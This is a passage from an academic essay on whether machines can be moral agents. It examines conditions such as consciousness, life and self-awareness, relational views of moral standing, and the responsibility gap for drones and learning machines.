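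But she too requires a kind of consciousness, since she considers access consciousness plainly necessary for moral agency. Parthemore and Whitby distinguish unreflective awareness from full self-consciousness, but they don't distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. They argue that a moral agent must be self-aware because it must know that it was the one who acted. A system could know this by tracking which acts are its own and using that information when it reasons, whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián similarly argues that a moral agent must represent itself in the first person, but he takes no position on whether that requires phenomenal consciousness. Parthemore and Whitby's argument from responsibility supports Sebastián's requirement, but it doesn't show that a moral agent must have felt experience.

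Parthemore and Whitby probably require more than access consciousness, since they refuse to equate consciousness with a global workspace, which is a mechanism for access. If they mean felt experience, they need another argument for it.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues independently of Parthemore and Whitby that a moral agent must be conscious. A moral zombie would behave exactly as people do, giving to charity or betraying a friend, without ever feeling guilt or sympathy. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She also follows David Hume in thinking that belief alone cannot move anyone to act morally. The "values" of a system without feeling would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

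Her 2021 claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, has dated. Language models now often change an answer when a user gives them a reason, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe AI agents that plan, use tools and reflect at length on moral questions. These capabilities do not affect her main claim, because a moral zombie would have them too.

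Véliz's argument seems weak as a claim about knowledge, to the extent that a zombie could learn everything about the woman's foot that bears on what it should do. It is stronger as a claim about caring. Semler replies that a nonconscious agent could want others to be well off, and might even have more desires for others than for itself, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying its own. Véliz would presumably call such a desire one more weighted item. Their disagreement is then about whether a desire is only a state that leads to action in the right way, or whether the agent must also feel it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who write about political personhood rather than blame, side with Semler. They argue that a system could have a sense of justice and a conception of the good without being sentient, though they don't believe any current system has either.

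### Being alive, or having evolved

The argument that a moral agent must be alive rests on its having something at stake, which does not require feeling. A bacterium has something at stake, although it presumably feels nothing. Someone who agreed with Véliz could still reject the life condition by supposing that a machine might feel without metabolising, though she suspects that feeling may need a biological body.

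It is not obvious why a moral agent needs a stake of her own, since morality is often about what is at stake for other people. A robot that wanted only for others to do well would have nothing to lose, but it could still see that the bystander mattered and take the longer road. Having a stake is easier to defend as a condition for punishment. Véliz observes that locking up a robot would only be for show, because only a being that values freedom can lose anything by it. But people also hold one another responsible by demanding an explanation or asking for the harm to be repaired, and these practices less clearly require the other party to have something to lose.

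Parthemore and Whitby leave room for artificial life, and they don't require it to have evolved. By contrast, Gudmunsen (2023) drops the consciousness requirement in his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*. He requires a moral agent to be autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, and he thinks evolution is the most promising way to give a machine both capacities.

He argues against requiring consciousness on the grounds that people don't know whether non-humans are conscious, so their judgements about which non-humans are moral agents can't depend on it. He compares this to a planet where half the water-like liquid is H2O, half is some other compound, and nobody can ever tell which is which. "Water" there would have to mean both. The comparison works only if nobody can ever tell whether animals and machines are conscious either. But his evidence, such as experts'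 disagreement over whether fish feel pain, shows only that nobody has settled the question yet.

Gudmunsen turns to evolution because he thinks designed machines usually get their moral judgements or aims from their designers, so their actions ultimately come from somebody else. His model is Avida, a research platform in which digital organisms live on a grid. Each organism carries out a "genome" of instructions in order, and random mutations occur when it reproduces. In one experiment, the organisms evolved to perform a demanding logical operation, even though some of the intermediate steps made them less competitive. In another, from 2011, researchers added a possible mutation for helping relatives at a disadvantage to themselves. Organisms that helped only their relatives did better than those that helped nobody or everyone.

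The researchers still chose the problems and the possible mutations, so Gudmunsen doesn't regard these organisms as autonomous. He proposes a digital world with its own physics, detailed down to something like cells, and an environment so varied that no way of life stays the best for long. If the designers generated 10,000 candidate worlds, they should pick one at random, because picking the most promising would bring their own aims back in. He thinks such a world would have a high chance of producing organisms about as responsive to moral reasons as chimpanzees are. He thinks full moral agents would be less likely, partly because conceptual language has evolved only once.

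Parthemore and Whitby borrow a definition of life that concerns a system's organisation, not its material. Avida's organisms don't seem to meet it, because they copy themselves but don't continually rebuild their own parts and boundary. Organisms that evolved from simulated cells might do so within their digital world, and would then seem to qualify. But Parthemore and Whitby also say that a model of a thing is not the thing, which would rule these organisms out. The two would have to explain why the right organisation is enough for life in a test tube but not in a computer. A cell that chemists designed molecule by molecule raises the reverse problem, because Parthemore and Whitby could accept it as alive, while Gudmunsen would probably doubt that anything descended from it by further design was autonomous.

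### Testing the three abilities

Parthemore and Whitby claim, but don't prove, that an agent that fails their five conditions can't meet their three behavioural criteria. These criteria are moving between principles and cases, flexibility in new situations, and surprise or frustration at violated expectations. A single lifeless system that met all three would overturn the claim, and language models are the obvious candidates.

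*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used ten quantitative analyses to study how 13 language models explain their answers to moral dilemmas. It graded the answers by stages of moral development like those the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. These models can state a principle but do not seem to base their choices on it. All 13 models were also far more consistent from one dilemma to the next than people are, so they may have learned a style of explanation that they apply to every case.

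*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) offers a sharper test of whether a model applies a principle. The experimenters prompt a model to adopt one ethical stance and then give it scenarios that differ only in small ways, so no one can explain away a contradiction by saying that the model switched moral theories. If a model told to reason as a strict Kantian condemned a lie to a landlord but excused the same lie to a neighbour, it would have failed to apply its principle.

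The ability must also work in the other direction, from cases to principles. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current language models cannot work out for themselves which principles they should follow, and that producing plausible moral judgements by predicting the next word is not moral reasoning. Working out which principles to follow demands more than Parthemore and Whitby's first ability, since an agent could draw a general rule from examples without adopting it. Lu also says that a system should be judged by what it can do, not by how it does it. By that standard, next-word prediction is no evidence either way, and only a test of whether models can derive principles would settle the question.

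The evidence on new situations is more favourable to machines. *MoralReason* (2025) found that models could learn to apply a moral framework to scenarios unlike those in training. The researchers took 680 morally ambiguous scenarios that people had annotated and added examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning about them. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, using a method that compares several answers to the same question. The reward depended both on the decision and on whether the reasoning suited the framework.

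So a system with no metabolism can apply a way of moral reasoning to unfamiliar cases, at least in writing. Parthemore and Whitby could answer that the framework means nothing to the model, because the researchers chose it and could as easily have chosen another. But parents also choose much of their children's morality, and the children can still apply it flexibly. The objection concerns whether the principles are the model's own, not whether it can use them.

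None of these experiments looked for surprise or frustration. Language models do have a quantity called surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a next word to which the model gives probability *p*. A word with a probability of one in 1,024 therefore has a surprisal of 10 bits. This measures how unlikely a word is, which has little to do with whether anyone did wrong. Another murder halfway through a crime novel is quite likely but still wrong. The word "expect" can mean either predicting that people will keep their promises or demanding that they do. Someone who works with a habitual liar may stop being surprised by the lies but still be frustrated by them.

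LIDA's designers came closer to what Parthemore and Whitby have in mind. After LIDA acts, an "expectation codelet" is supposed to bring any gap between the predicted and actual results to attention so that the system can learn from it. Wallach and colleagues wanted these expectations to cover whether an action turned out morally well or badly. This would give a machine that is not alive a working form of surprise, though it would concern the machine's own actions more than other people's wrongs.

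Written expressions of indignation are poor evidence because language models are trained on so many of them. Newen and Bartels did not have this problem with their criteria for animals, since animals do not learn to look startled from text. It would be more informative to see whether a system starts checking another agent's work, without being told to, after that agent cheats it on a shared task. The test should also cover cases where the cheating did the system no harm.

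## Relational views and treating machines as if they were moral agents

On the relational view, moral standing arises from how people encounter and treat a being, so it is a mistake to look for it in a property that a machine has or lacks, such as frustration. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh both defended this view in their 2012 symposium papers. They don't mention Parthemore and Whitby, but they object to any argument that relies on such properties, and the five conditions are one example.

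### Against the list of properties

Gunkel (2012), in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, discusses moral agents and moral patients separately. Philosophers long reserved moral agency for human beings, and in practice for only some of them. Later they made being a person the criterion, and since they couldn't agree on what makes a person, many turned to consciousness. But they have no agreed definition of consciousness either, and nobody can observe another mind directly to check for it. Gunkel concludes that it remains an open question whether machines can be moral agents and, strictly speaking, whether human beings are.

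Gunkel finds the same trouble with moral patients. Animal-rights philosophers ask whether a being can suffer, and dental students already train on a robot, Simroid, that cries out when they hurt it. Most people would say that Simroid isn't really in pain. Gunkel replies with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that nobody can build a computer that feels pain because nobody has a settled concept of pain to build from. An engineer who did build one to prove that people can wrong a machine might wrong the machine by building it.

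Gunkel infers that people decide who has moral standing instead of discovering it, and that they are responsible for that decision. This is a modest defence of machines, since he doesn't claim that any machine suffers or is to blame for anything. But the inference seems too quick, because people can recognise pain without an agreed theory of it, as dentists do when they give an injection before drilling. And if nobody can show whether a machine qualifies for moral standing, Gunkel needs a further reason to call its exclusion suspect.

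Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Who Cares about Robots?*, objects on more practical grounds. No existing robot comes near full moral agency, so a philosopher with a list of conditions can only conclude that the robot doesn't meet them. Yet people sense that some robots are more than mere machines, and the list doesn't help them understand that experience or decide whether to act on it. Coeckelbergh would instead study the relation between people and robots. An engineer sees the robot in her laboratory as a system, while the firm that sells it may present it as a companion or a household slave, and each view affects how people treat it. He doesn't think these views are all equally good. He thinks people can judge only from a human point of view, but could still come to extend moral concern to robots, as they have begun to do with animals.

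Coeckelbergh uses "moral status" for both moral agents and moral patients. He complains about the high threshold for agency, but his conclusion is about extending moral concern to patients. Someone could therefore accept that conclusion along with all five of Parthemore and Whitby's conditions.

### Virtual responsibility

Three years earlier, Coeckelbergh (2009) had given a relational account of agents in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*. He starts from the usual requirement that a responsible agent act freely and know what she is doing. Nobody can verify this directly, even in humans. A court can't inspect the defendant's will at the moment of the crime, so it reconstructs the scene and tries to imagine what the situation was like for the criminal and the victim.

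Coeckelbergh calls responsibility virtual when people ascribe it on the basis of appearances. He thinks people are justified in ascribing it to a robot to the extent that the robot appears similar to themselves. A speed bump changes how people drive, but nobody experiences it as an agent. Virtual responsibility warrants at most virtual blame and punishment.

Courts have to rely on appearances, but that doesn't show that responsibility consists in them. Suppose a court convicts a man and then learns that he was sleepwalking. People would say that the verdict had been wrong all along, not that he was responsible until the new evidence came in. Coeckelbergh could reply that the new evidence is only a further appearance, and he allows that some reconstructions are more adequate than others. But it is hard to say what makes a reconstruction more adequate, if not that it is closer to what happened.

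He seems to have kept to this general approach. The subtitle of his 2023 article *How to Do Robots with Words*, "A Performative View of the Moral Status of ...", suggests that he still thinks people partly create moral status by what they say and do.

### Kicking a robot dog

Parthemore and Whitby also have an "as if" view, in which taking the moral stance towards something means treating it, in some limited way, as if it were a moral agent. Their main example is the AIBO, a robot dog that Sony made from 1999 to 2006. They think kicking an AIBO is immoral in a way that abusing a laptop isn't.

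The difference lies in what the machine resembles. An artefact can resemble a living thing in its looks, its behaviour and the role people give it, and Parthemore and Whitby consider looks the least important. The AIBO looks only vaguely like a dog, but it behaves rather more like one and, most importantly, Sony marketed it for the role of a pet. Whoever kicks it is kicking something that she or somebody else might well relate to as people relate to dogs. Parthemore and Whitby think people can hardly help responding this way. In the 1970s, users of ELIZA were angry when someone interrupted their "private" conversations with it.

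They call kicking a robot dog "intrinsically immoral" and say explicitly that their argument doesn't depend on whether people who do it will go on to kick real dogs. The philosopher Daniel Tigard cites them in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), in a note about Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it leads to cruelty to people. This is slightly misleading, because although Tigard cites them only as related discussion, a reader could easily think they agree with Kant on this point.

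The AIBO example doesn't fit Parthemore and Whitby's definition of the moral stance very well. Real dogs presumably have no explicit concept of right and wrong, so they aren't moral agents by the five conditions. Someone who spares the AIBO because it resembles a dog is treating it as a moral patient, something she could wrong. She needn't imagine that it could be responsible for knocking over a vase. So the "moral stance" covers both caring about a thing and holding it responsible, but the robot dog example requires only caring.

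Even so, they concede a good deal to Coeckelbergh. They say that claims about consciousness can't by themselves settle whether to take the moral stance. They also derive a duty from the relationship in which people place a machine, whatever goes on inside it. But they don't think that how people treat a machine changes what it is. On their view, an AIBO that someone has kept as a pet for ten years is no more a moral agent than it was when new.

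### Drones and the responsibility gap

Parthemore and Whitby want people to resist taking the moral stance toward military robots. If an "autonomous" robot malfunctioned and killed a dozen civilians, the word would suggest that the robot had made a decision, though its builders may have meant only that nobody was directly controlling it at that moment. Reporters make this worse when they write "killed by a drone" instead of saying that a soldier used one. Parthemore and Whitby would divide the responsibility among the operator, the manufacturer and those who gave the orders, up the chain of command, and assign none to the robot. Coeckelbergh's virtual responsibility is harder to exclude from military cases, because it depends on the appearance of agency, which is what worries them.

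They are less convincing on how people should treat the robots themselves. They rate abusing a battlefield robot as roughly equivalent to abusing a laptop because the robot, unlike an AIBO, doesn't look like a person or an animal. But they say earlier that looks matter least, and they mention soldiers who bond with their robots in combat. If role counts for most, a robot that a whole unit regards as a comrade seems to have a better claim to good treatment than an AIBO.

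Naming the responsible people is also harder when a machine learns. Behdadi and Munthe discuss the problem as Andreas Matthias posed it in 2004. The makers and operators of a learning machine can no longer predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for it. If nobody can sensibly blame the machine either, there is a responsibility gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person agree to take on the responsibility, but this leaves the gap open whenever nobody has agreed. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that a state or a regulator could assign the responsibility instead. They also point out that a volunteer can't relieve a true moral agent of deserved blame. Parthemore and Whitby avoid this difficulty because they think no existing machine deserves blame.

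Champagne and Tonkens would agree with Parthemore and Whitby that the responsible people should be named in advance. This doesn't answer Matthias by itself, because naming an officer doesn't make it fair to blame her for something she couldn't foresee. But she could foresee that the weapon was unpredictable. If she deploys it anyway, she risks other people's lives, and others can fairly blame her for that even if nobody could have predicted who would die.

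### Torrance's gardener

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, answers Gunkel and Coeckelbergh directly. He thanks Parthemore and Whitby for discussions but doesn't cite them. His example is a household's humanoid robot gardener, which has a silicon-based brain. Its owner regularly mistreats it when the mowing or weeding isn't good enough, and it gives convincing signs of distress. Torrance asks whether the robot really feels distress and whether the owner's behaviour is acceptable.

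Torrance is a realist, meaning he thinks both questions have correct answers even if nobody can ever be sure of them. He also thinks whether the treatment is acceptable depends a great deal on whether the robot feels anything. A social-relationist, as he describes the position, denies that any correct answer exists beyond the attitudes society comes to adopt.

The realist can therefore say that a whole society has made a mistake. People who wrongly believe that vast numbers of machines have feelings may squander resources that humans need, while people who wrongly deny it may inflict suffering on an enormous scale. Torrance is unpersuaded by the objection that nobody can observe another mind. He replies that astronomers may disagree about what would prove that there is life on a distant planet, but whether it exists is still not a matter of convention. He also imagines robots meeting for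 the 500th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth and debating whether humans are conscious. Few humans listening would agree with the robots who argued that there was no fact of the matter.

Torrance's description is slightly unfair to his opponents. Coeckelbergh denies that moral status is purely subjective, and Gunkel insists that people are responsible for where they draw the line. But suppose the owner and all her neighbours agree that the robot gardener has no moral status. A relationist who wants to criticise them has to appeal to something other than their existing relation with it, and the obvious candidate is how the robot feels.

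It is less clear that this realism works for moral agents. Torrance lists eleven conditions that could help people judge whether a machine is conscious in hard cases. One is self-maintenance of the kind Parthemore and Whitby require for life, and another is a life history with something like an infancy, which they don't require. He treats the list as a draft whose items people will weigh differently, and uses it mainly to decide which machines are moral patients. He discusses responsibility in a footnote, where he warns, as Parthemore and Whitby do, that people who assign too much of it to machines may hide what humans should bear. He also warns that people who assign too much to humans may deny machines credit they are due, a concern Parthemore and Whitby don't raise.

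Parthemore and Whitby themselves say that a moral agent needs other moral agents around her, which suggests that responsibility is partly social in a way that pain is not. A person can be in pain without anybody else knowing about it, but it is less clear that anyone could be responsible in a world where nobody had ever held anybody to account.

### Is responsibility a fact or a response?

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, asks whether responsibility consists of facts people can discover about an agent or depends on how they react to her. On the factual view, people first establish that someone is responsible and then hold her responsible. Tigard favours the view, which he takes from Strawson and his successors, that the practice of holding one another responsible comes first. He regards the two views as ends of a continuum and doubts that many philosophers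 are at either end.

Tigard thinks AI is too unlike human beings to be responsible in the way people are, but that people's practices are flexible enough to include it in other ways. He cites, among other cases, a security robot at a Stanford shopping centre that, according to a mother, injured her small son in 2016. If the mother had shouted at the robot, and its makers had designed it to register anger and keep further away from toddlers afterwards, she would have done something like holding it responsible, and it would have worked. Tigard admits that such mechanisms fall short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to succeed against a system more intelligent than humans.

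Parthemore and Whitby could accept all this, provided someone also asked why the company let the robot near toddlers. They disagree with Tigard over the word "appropriately" in their definition of a moral agent. They think facts about the agent make it appropriate to hold her responsible, whereas Tigard thinks this depends much more on the practice of holding people responsible. The difficulty for him is that people who take part in this practice keep appealing to facts about the agent. For example, they withdraw blame when they learn that someone was drugged, and they don't think they are changing the rules by doing so.

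### Practices instead of conditions

Behdadi and Munthe want to replace the search for conditions of moral agency with the question of which practices should include machines. They think the search doesn't help anyone decide what to do with an actual machine. On their approach, people might give more responsibility over time to a machine that learns and develops, as they do with a child, depending on how valuable its work is and what harm it could do.

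They also recommend caution, meaning that it is better to include something that isn't a moral agent than to exclude something that is. But neither error is safe, as Parthemore and Whitby's drone example shows. If people wrongly treat a drone as a moral agent, the officers who sent it may escape blame.

The conditions also remain relevant. For instance, before people let a machine take part in the practice of apologising, they have to ask whether it understands what it did. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this, since they would still use the old criteria to help decide who should take part.

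They cite Parthemore and Whitby's 2013 article for the idea that moral agency is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. But Parthemore and Whitby say the article keeps the definition from the 2012 paper, in which a moral agent is an agent that others can appropriately hold responsible. Under that definition, a moral agent has no further status to reach before it can be held responsible. The cited idea is correct only about particular events, since a moral agent isn't responsible for breaking a window if somebody pushed her through it. What Parthemore and Whitby do call necessary but not sufficient is their set of five conditions for moral agency. This matters because some writers want machines to be moral agents that are never responsible for anything, and Parthemore and Whitby's definition rules that out.

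### Would the five conditions exclude people?

Behdadi and Munthe warn of what they call a demarcation problem. A criterion that keeps machines out of these practices may also exclude some humans who belong in them, and loosening it to include all those humans may let in machines that don't belong. They are unsure how serious the problem is, and they don't apply it to the five conditions.

The requirements of a body and of life exclude hardly anyone. People with implicit biases can still meet the requirement of self-awareness, though Tigard notes that, going by research on such biases, very few people may be moral agents in a robust sense. A manager who unknowingly marks down applicants for their accents can still think of herself as the author of what she does, and at most she has an excuse on this occasion.

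The problem is the requirement of sophisticated concepts. A woman with an intellectual disability might know that it is wrong to take her housemates' money, and apologise when she has done it, but be unable to generalise from several wrongs to a wider class and have no explicit idea of what morality is. Her housemates hold her responsible, and she might be insulted if they stopped. Yet on a strict reading of the five conditions, she isn't a moral agent. Parthemore and Whitby could reply that the housemates are taking the moral stance towards her. That reply might work for a small child whose parents scold her partly to teach her, but it is condescending when applied to an adult.

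Parthemore and Whitby have a better reply, which is that their conceptual map might show the woman to be competent about money and promises, if not about principles. But the same leniency could then be extended to a machine with patchy moral concepts, which may do better than she does on principles. If the machine's self-awareness is also in dispute, the main reason left to exclude it is that it isn't alive. Parthemore and Whitby can therefore escape the demarcation problem only by relying on the requirement that a moral agent be alive, which of their conditions has the least to do with why people blame one another.

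Companies are also a difficulty, because people hold them responsible and fine them, although a company presumably isn't alive in Parthemore and Whitby's sense and has no awareness of itself. Parthemore and Whitby themselves list the manufacturer among those who share responsibility for a battlefield robot. If they mean certain people who work there, they still have to say which people, and if they mean the company, they are holding responsible something that doesn't meet their conditions.
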